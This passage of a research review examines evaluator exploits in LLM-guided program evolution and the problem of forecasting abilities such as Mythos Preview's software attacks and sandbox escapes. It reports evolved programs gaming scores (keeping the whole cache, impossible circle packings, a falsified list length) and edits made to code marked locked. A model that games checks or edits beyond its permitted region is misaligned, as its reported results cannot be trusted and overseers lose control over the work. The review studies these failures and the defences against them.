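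While a language model reads a prompt, it stores data about every token in a memory called the key-value cache. For long prompts, the cache can take up more memory than the model. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to find rules for discarding most of the cache. They scored each rule by the model's accuracy on a set of long-text tasks after the rule was applied.

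Each program rates the tokens and returns the k tokens to keep. It calls a library function that rearranges the whole list so that the k best tokens come last, then selects those k with the five characters `[-k:]`. Without these characters, a program given eight tokens and k = 2 returns all eight instead of two.

In two of four runs, the language model left them out. The evaluator did not check the size of the output, so both programs kept the entire cache and scored 95.6. Poudel and colleagues added a size check, restored the missing characters, and tested the programs again with 88 percent of the cache discarded:

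| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Keep everything | 95.7 |
| The rule that Poudel and colleagues finally chose | 84.6 |
| Best earlier method in the comparison | 70.6 |
| First faulty program, corrected | 68.2 |
| Second faulty program, corrected | 27.0 |

The score of 95.6 had hidden a large difference between the two programs, because neither program's ratings had any effect when it kept every token.

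The second failure happened in a longer run. After 1,073 steps, the best program scored 90.7 and used the same three signals as the rule in the second row. By step 1,264, a program scoring 95.6 had replaced it. The new program had also lost the five characters, although they were now in a part of the code that comments marked as locked.

Only comments in the file marked the code as locked. OpenEvolve's standard prompt contained no warning that any code was off limits, and the software that applied the language model's edits accepted changes anywhere in the file. The size check added after the first failure evidently did not protect this run either. Poudel and colleagues propose rejecting edits outside the permitted region, mentioning the rule in the prompt, and checking the output. They also now classify a wrong-sized output as invalid, so it can't earn a score.

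### Defences before, during and after a run

AlphaEvolve's interface includes a critique agent, a language model that looks for known loopholes in the setup before a run starts. Users found it helpful, and Bäuerle and colleagues say it was effective against common exploits. But exploits still appeared often during runs, and the study did not measure how many the agent had prevented. A search for known loopholes is also unlikely to catch an exploit like the redefined list until somebody has seen it.

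In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) tested a defence that works during the run. In their system, Vesper, a second agent reads each new program and stops it from becoming a parent if it seems to exploit the evaluator. The task was to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible.

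Some programs scored more than 10 billion. The circles can't have a total area greater than 1, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are the same size. The sum therefore can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88.

The table shows the runs in which agents had no access to the history of earlier attempts. Each row combines two runs.

| Model writing the programs | Second agent | Programs flagged | Highest score | Highest score after removing impossible ones |
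|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | Not checked | Over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | Not checked | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

With access to the history, the stronger model's flagged share rose to 16.6 percent, while the weaker model's stayed at zero. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit the evaluator more. Two models and one task are limited evidence for a general trend, but the weaker model's smaller number of programs probably doesn't explain the difference between the two. At a rate of 7.8 percent, the weaker model would have had about seven or eight flagged programs per run.

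They also write that the second agent improved the stronger model's results. The table doesn't support this, since the best valid score was the same with and without the agent. The agent did keep impossible scores out of the results, but an upper limit of 2.88 would have done that too. An agent that reads code is more useful when an exploit produces a believable score, as Cloudcast's understated prices did. The agent also uses part of the budget, and the runs that included it produced fewer programs.

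Exact checking has the best record of preventing exploits. Oved and colleagues found none among the best programs from 120 runs on each of two geometry problems, one of them circle packing, because both evaluators fully checked the answers. Vesper's circle-packing runs show that this protection comes from the evaluator, not from the problem being mathematical.

Georgiev and colleagues backed some of their results with proofs. They used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets in finite grids. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction. The evaluator could test a construction only on particular grid sizes, so another Google system, Deep Think, wrote a proof that one three-dimensional construction always works. A third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proofs for four and five dimensions were too hard to translate,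 so the researchers checked them by hand. A proof covers the cases that no test reached, but it needs a goal that somebody can state exactly, which rules out goals such as "a good jailbreak".

### How much evolution contributes

A language model can also write programs without evolution. In independent sampling, the model writes each program from the task description alone, and the researcher keeps the best one. If this works as well as the full loop, evolutionary selection contributes little to the results.

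Comparisons of evolutionary search with independent sampling usually give both methods the same number of programs. Oved and colleagues point out that this is unfair, because a prompt in the evolutionary loop also contains the parent program and some earlier ones. An evolved program used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. They therefore gave both methods the same number of tokens, so sampling got about six times as many attempts. They also removed the exploits.

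The table shows the best evolved score divided by the best sampled score. Each range covers the three evolutionary systems.

| Task | With GPT-5 mini | With a second model |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem (spreading points out in a triangle) | 1.23 to 1.28 | 1.17 to 1.26 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Circle packing | 1.01 to 1.04 | 1.01 to 1.07 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Cloudcast | 0.99 to 1.05 | 1.53 to 1.59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
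| Transaction scheduling | 1.02 to 1.04 | 1.15 to 1.25 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| PRISM (scheduling requests to language models) | 1.00 | 1.06 to 1.15 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution beat sampling by 5 percent or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. Before the audit, its largest advantage was on transaction scheduling, where AdaEvolve scored 5.06 times as high as sampling. Without the exploit, the ratio was 1.02.

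Oved and colleagues go too far in concluding that evolution's advantage over independent sampling "largely vanishes". With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution won all nine comparisons, by about 30 percent on average. The comparison also stopped when the independent samples ran out, while the evolved programs were still improving.

Small percentage differences can also matter. The best human circle packing in Ishibashi and colleagues' comparison scored 2.634, and AlphaEvolve improved on it by less than 0.1 percent, scoring 2.6358. EvoX's best packing reached 2.636 and its ratio to sampling was 1.04, so the best independent sample must have scored about 2.55 or less. That is within a few percent of EvoX's score but well short of the human best.

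Other evidence suggests that much of the progress comes from better proposals. Vesper's agents can run and debug a program before they submit it. With GPT-5.2-Codex and no second agent, Vesper produced 452 programs and reached 2.636. OpenEvolve, using the same model and number of tokens, produced 1,510 programs but reached only 2.541.

People also contribute a great deal. In the cache study, the researchers' starting program for the final search already scored about 91.2, and evolution raised the score by about 0.2 by adjusting two weights. The researchers also ran five separate 500-step searches from a weaker starting program, and none of the evolved programs used any of the three signals that made the final rule work, although all three were available. AlphaEvolve did much better on one problem as soon as Georgiev and colleagues told it how small an answer was possible.

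### Old and new exploits compared

Many of these exploits closely resemble those of classical genetic programming.

| Weakness in the evaluator | Random changes | Changes by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't check that the output is complete | A sorting program returned an empty list | A scheduler dropped 297 of 300 transactions |
| It counts a failure as a success | Crashing programs passed tests | Jailbreaks that crashed the server counted as successful |
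| It relies on something the candidate controls | A program deleted the files with the correct answers | A transfer plan listed its own prices, and a list reported its own length |
| It doesn't check a limit properly | Sleeping programs never reached a limit on processor time | A cache rule kept every token |

Replacing random mutation with a language model therefore didn't remove the familiar exploits. This supports the view that a weak evaluator combined with selection is enough to produce them. It doesn't show how much selection adds, because Oved and colleagues count exploits only in the evolutionary runs. Counting them in the independent samples would help show how much of the exploitation comes from the language model's proposals and how much from selection.

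The main difference is how complicated a single change can be. A random mutation could easily delete five characters. The redefined list needs a new class, a false length, and code that returns the new list, and none of these would raise the score alone. A language model can write all three parts at once, whereas classical genetic programming would have to assemble them by luck and GenProg could use only code already in the program.

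Weimer's old advice to ask whether an empty program could pass would have helped with several of the simpler cases. A cache rule that discards nothing gets the best possible accuracy, and a nearly empty schedule finishes almost immediately. Asking this would not have revealed the redefined list, because an evaluator that rejected every empty answer could still have accepted a false length.

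## Abilities that training did not target

Untargeted abilities are harder to foresee than exploits. A researcher can look for exploits by asking what other behavior would earn a high score, but this doesn't reveal an untargeted ability, because the score doesn't measure it. For example, the loss used to train a language model measures only how well the model predicts the next word, yet these models can translate, write programs and do arithmetic.

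### Many skills behind one number

Text prediction rewards such skills indirectly, because any skill that helps to predict some text lowers the loss a little. A model has to multiply to predict what follows "17 times 24 is", and it has to translate to continue a French version of an English sentence.

The change in average loss is usually too small to notice. Suppose multiplication matters for one word in 10,000, and learning it raises the probability of the right word from 1 to 90 percent. The loss on those words falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but the average over all words falls by only 0.00045. If the average loss is 2, that is a drop of about 0.02 percent, and learning some other skill could have caused a drop of the same size.

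Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks learn separate skills one at a time, the most frequently useful first. According to *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), this would explain how overall improvement can look smooth even when it consists of many separate jumps. The proposal also suggests a rough way to forecast the order in which skills will appear, but a developer would need a list of the skills and an estimate of how often text requires each.

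*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. Once one model has shown an ability, a developer can expect it in others trained on that data to the same loss. The finding doesn't help the developer predict what the first model to reach a lower loss will be able to do.

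Extrapolating task performance from models with higher losses often fails. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. The pattern could also depend on the experimental set-up. On a test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one study and improved steadily in another.

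### The dispute over sudden gains

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that extrapolating from the smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers measured performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that all-or-nothing measures such as exact match showed sharp jumps, while the probability models assigned to the right words improved smoothly.

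*Brain in a Vat* (2023) reduces the argument to the curve xⁿ. Suppose a model must get all n steps of a task right to succeed. If it gets each step right with probability x, independently of the others, its chance of success is xⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 5-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 61% |
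| 0.999 | 99.5% | 95% |

Raising the accuracy per step from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the success rate on the 50-step task from about 0.5 percent to about 60 percent. If a researcher gave the weaker model 100 such tasks, it would have a 60 percent chance of failing them all, in which case it would seem to lack the ability.

The jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole task done. The argument implies that people can predict it by measuring the steps. This works only if they know what the steps are and no step is much harder than the rest.

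Some jumps also remain when the measure changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which performance improved only after the loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous measures. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the usual design for language models, needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty. Although this is a single, specially chosen task, it shows that measurement doesn't explain every jump.

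These cases can be hard to tell apart beforehand, because a row of zero scores may come from a model that gets 90 percent of the steps right or from one that can't do the task at all.

### Forecasting from hints

Making the task easier is one way to tell such models apart. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models part of a worked solution and measured how their accuracy rose as that part got longer. A model that scored near zero unaided often scored well above zero when given half the words of the solution.

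Hints and scale turned out to be partly interchangeable. Suppose that each time a model's training computation grows tenfold, it needs a third less of the solution to reach the same accuracy. A complete solution is then worth three tenfold increases, so a small model's score with the full solution predicts the unaided score of a model with 1,000 times the computation. The researchers fitted one formula to all the measurements:

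accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of the model's size or training computation, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. F is a floor for models that can't yet do the task, and L and A are the curve's lower and upper limits. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for a model without hints.

In the most detailed test, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced each word the tested model wrote. Based on results from models trained with at most 10²⁰ calculations, the formula predicted how a model trained with 10²³ would score on school mathematics problems. The prediction was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9 percent, while an ordinary extrapolation from the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three sets of questions, hints reduced the median prediction error from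 21 points to 4.3.

The main comparisons leave out families in which every model scored zero without hints, so they give little evidence of how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. The method's accuracy also depended heavily on training several copies of each small model. With only the original copies, the average error in the detailed test was 10.2 points instead of 3.3.

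The method also requires problems with verified solutions. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) similarly requires successful attempts from models that have already had the further training, which it uses to rank untrained candidates for coding agents. Its rankings agreed closely with later performance across ten pairs of models. Both methods can forecast an ability that somebody has named and that some person or model already has, but they cannot produce a list of abilities to check.

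Naming the ability may not be enough to forecast it either. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI capability milestones and concluded that a milestone can be well defined even when the public evidence is too poor to forecast it.

### A model that was seven months ahead

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at attacking software. In an earlier experiment, its predecessor Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working attacks. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this, and that the ability followed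 from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. By that account the ability was untargeted, although training on programming presumably rewarded many of the skills it needs.

The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of hacking ability into one index. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mythos Preview's lead was in attacking known flaws. Whether the model was also much better at finding new ones is unclear, because companies greatly increased their spending on the search at the same time. In the heavily audited software curl, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

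People had foreseen the direction of this change better than its size. A month before the announcement, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and that this gap was unlikely to last "very long". Anthropic was right, but it did not give a date or estimate how good the attacks would be.

Most forecasts of test scores for 2025 were fairly close, but those for hacking were much too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey of 421 people, many of whom expected rapid progress. Their median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. On Cybench, a set of hacking competition tasks, they expected the best score to rise from 35 to 62 percent, and it reached 82. Some forecasters had assumed that developers would avoid reporting high scores on such a test.

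The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that models can complete. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this time was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Over a year, the time grows about threefold at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends. AISI says that its trend line is not a prediction. The new models also did so well on its longest tasks that AISI could no longer measure their abilities precisely.

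Epoch AI's figure of seven months is the distance from a trend line that the group drew after the model's release, partly from tests that also came out after it, so it is not the error of a published forecast either.

AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve* gives the results, which can be used to check the arithmetic of compounding steps. The third column assumes that all steps are equally hard and that a run ends at its first failure.

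| Model | Average steps completed | Expected share of runs finished | Runs actually finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |

The average rose by six steps, while the number of finished runs went from none to three. Someone who looked only at finished runs would have seen a new ability appear. Both models finished fewer runs than the simple formula predicts, which suggests that some of the later steps were harder than the rest, though ten runs are too few to be sure. A later version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten.

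### Do the parts predict the whole?

In Avida, EQU evolved only when simpler functions also earned energy. If trained models resembled Avida's organisms in this respect, a developer could predict a complex ability by testing for its component skills. Several groups have trained models on component skills and then tested them on the combination.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, invented biographies so that a model could not already know the facts. The combined task required two skills, recalling facts from training and using new facts in the prompt. For example, the prompt might name a newspaper's chief editor, and the model would have to remember who that editor's business partner was and what the partner did for a living. The table shows the percentage of combined questions that models answered correctly after supervised training.

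| Training | Familiar patterns of relations | New patterns | Patterns with new relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 35 | 28 | 24 |
| The combined task | 90 | 76 | 18 |

Having both skills was therefore not enough. After reinforcement learning on combined questions, the model that had learned the skills separately improved greatly and generalised well, even to new relations. Models that had not learned both skills first did not generalise well on all three kinds of question. Knowing that a skill was missing would have been enough to predict this failure, but predicting success would have required knowing both that the skills were present and what training came next.

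Reinforcement learning on single operations usually does little to improve a model's performance on tasks that combine them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained some models on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and others on sequences of operations. Training on sequences improved both kinds of task, but training on single operations barely helped with sequences. In the hardest version, which requires combining separate branches of a calculation at the end, all the models did almost perfectly on the single operations, but the model trained only on those soon fell to nearly zero on the full task as the problems grew.

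He and colleagues give two reasons. Errors compound over a sequence, and a sequence leads to intermediate states that practice on single operations may never include. The second reason is a problem for the 50-step arithmetic, because accuracy may be higher on isolated steps than on the same steps in the middle of a task.

Robots show a similar gap. In *ATOM-Bench* (2026), one control model succeeded at 83.3 percent of single skills but only 15.8 percent of new tasks that combined them. If the failures were independent, a task would need about ten skills in a row to bring success down that far. *ATOM-Bench* attributes most of the remaining failures to combining the skills, since the model had learned most of the individual skills.

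Researchers still disagree about how much practice a model needs at combining skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model to solve longer chains of algebra problems if it had already seen some two-part examples. Without them, the model did not improve, although it had the component skills. By contrast, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it already had. A little practice can help a lot. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on three-part problems from 40 to 69 percent.

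How component skills fit together also affects which combinations a model learns first. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) followed a model as it learned the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. It mastered expressions that split the work evenly between two halves before it mastered long, lopsided ones, an order that would not be apparent from a list of the component skills.

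ExploitBench divides an attack on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, into an ordered list of 16 capabilities in five tiers. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that every model tested could trigger the flaws in V8, but only models since Opus 4.6 could build anything useful from them inside V8's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage. Only Mythos Preview reliably escaped the sandbox, and it gained full control in 21 of 41 cases.

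If this ladder had existed in February 2026, a test of Opus 4.6 would have shown that escaping the sandbox was the next step, but not that the next model would take that step and, in half of the cases, all the remaining ones. Another test measures how much simulated money a model can steal from faulty financial programs. The same researchers had expected the rapid growth in this amount to level off eventually, but its doubling time fell from 1.1 months to 0.7.
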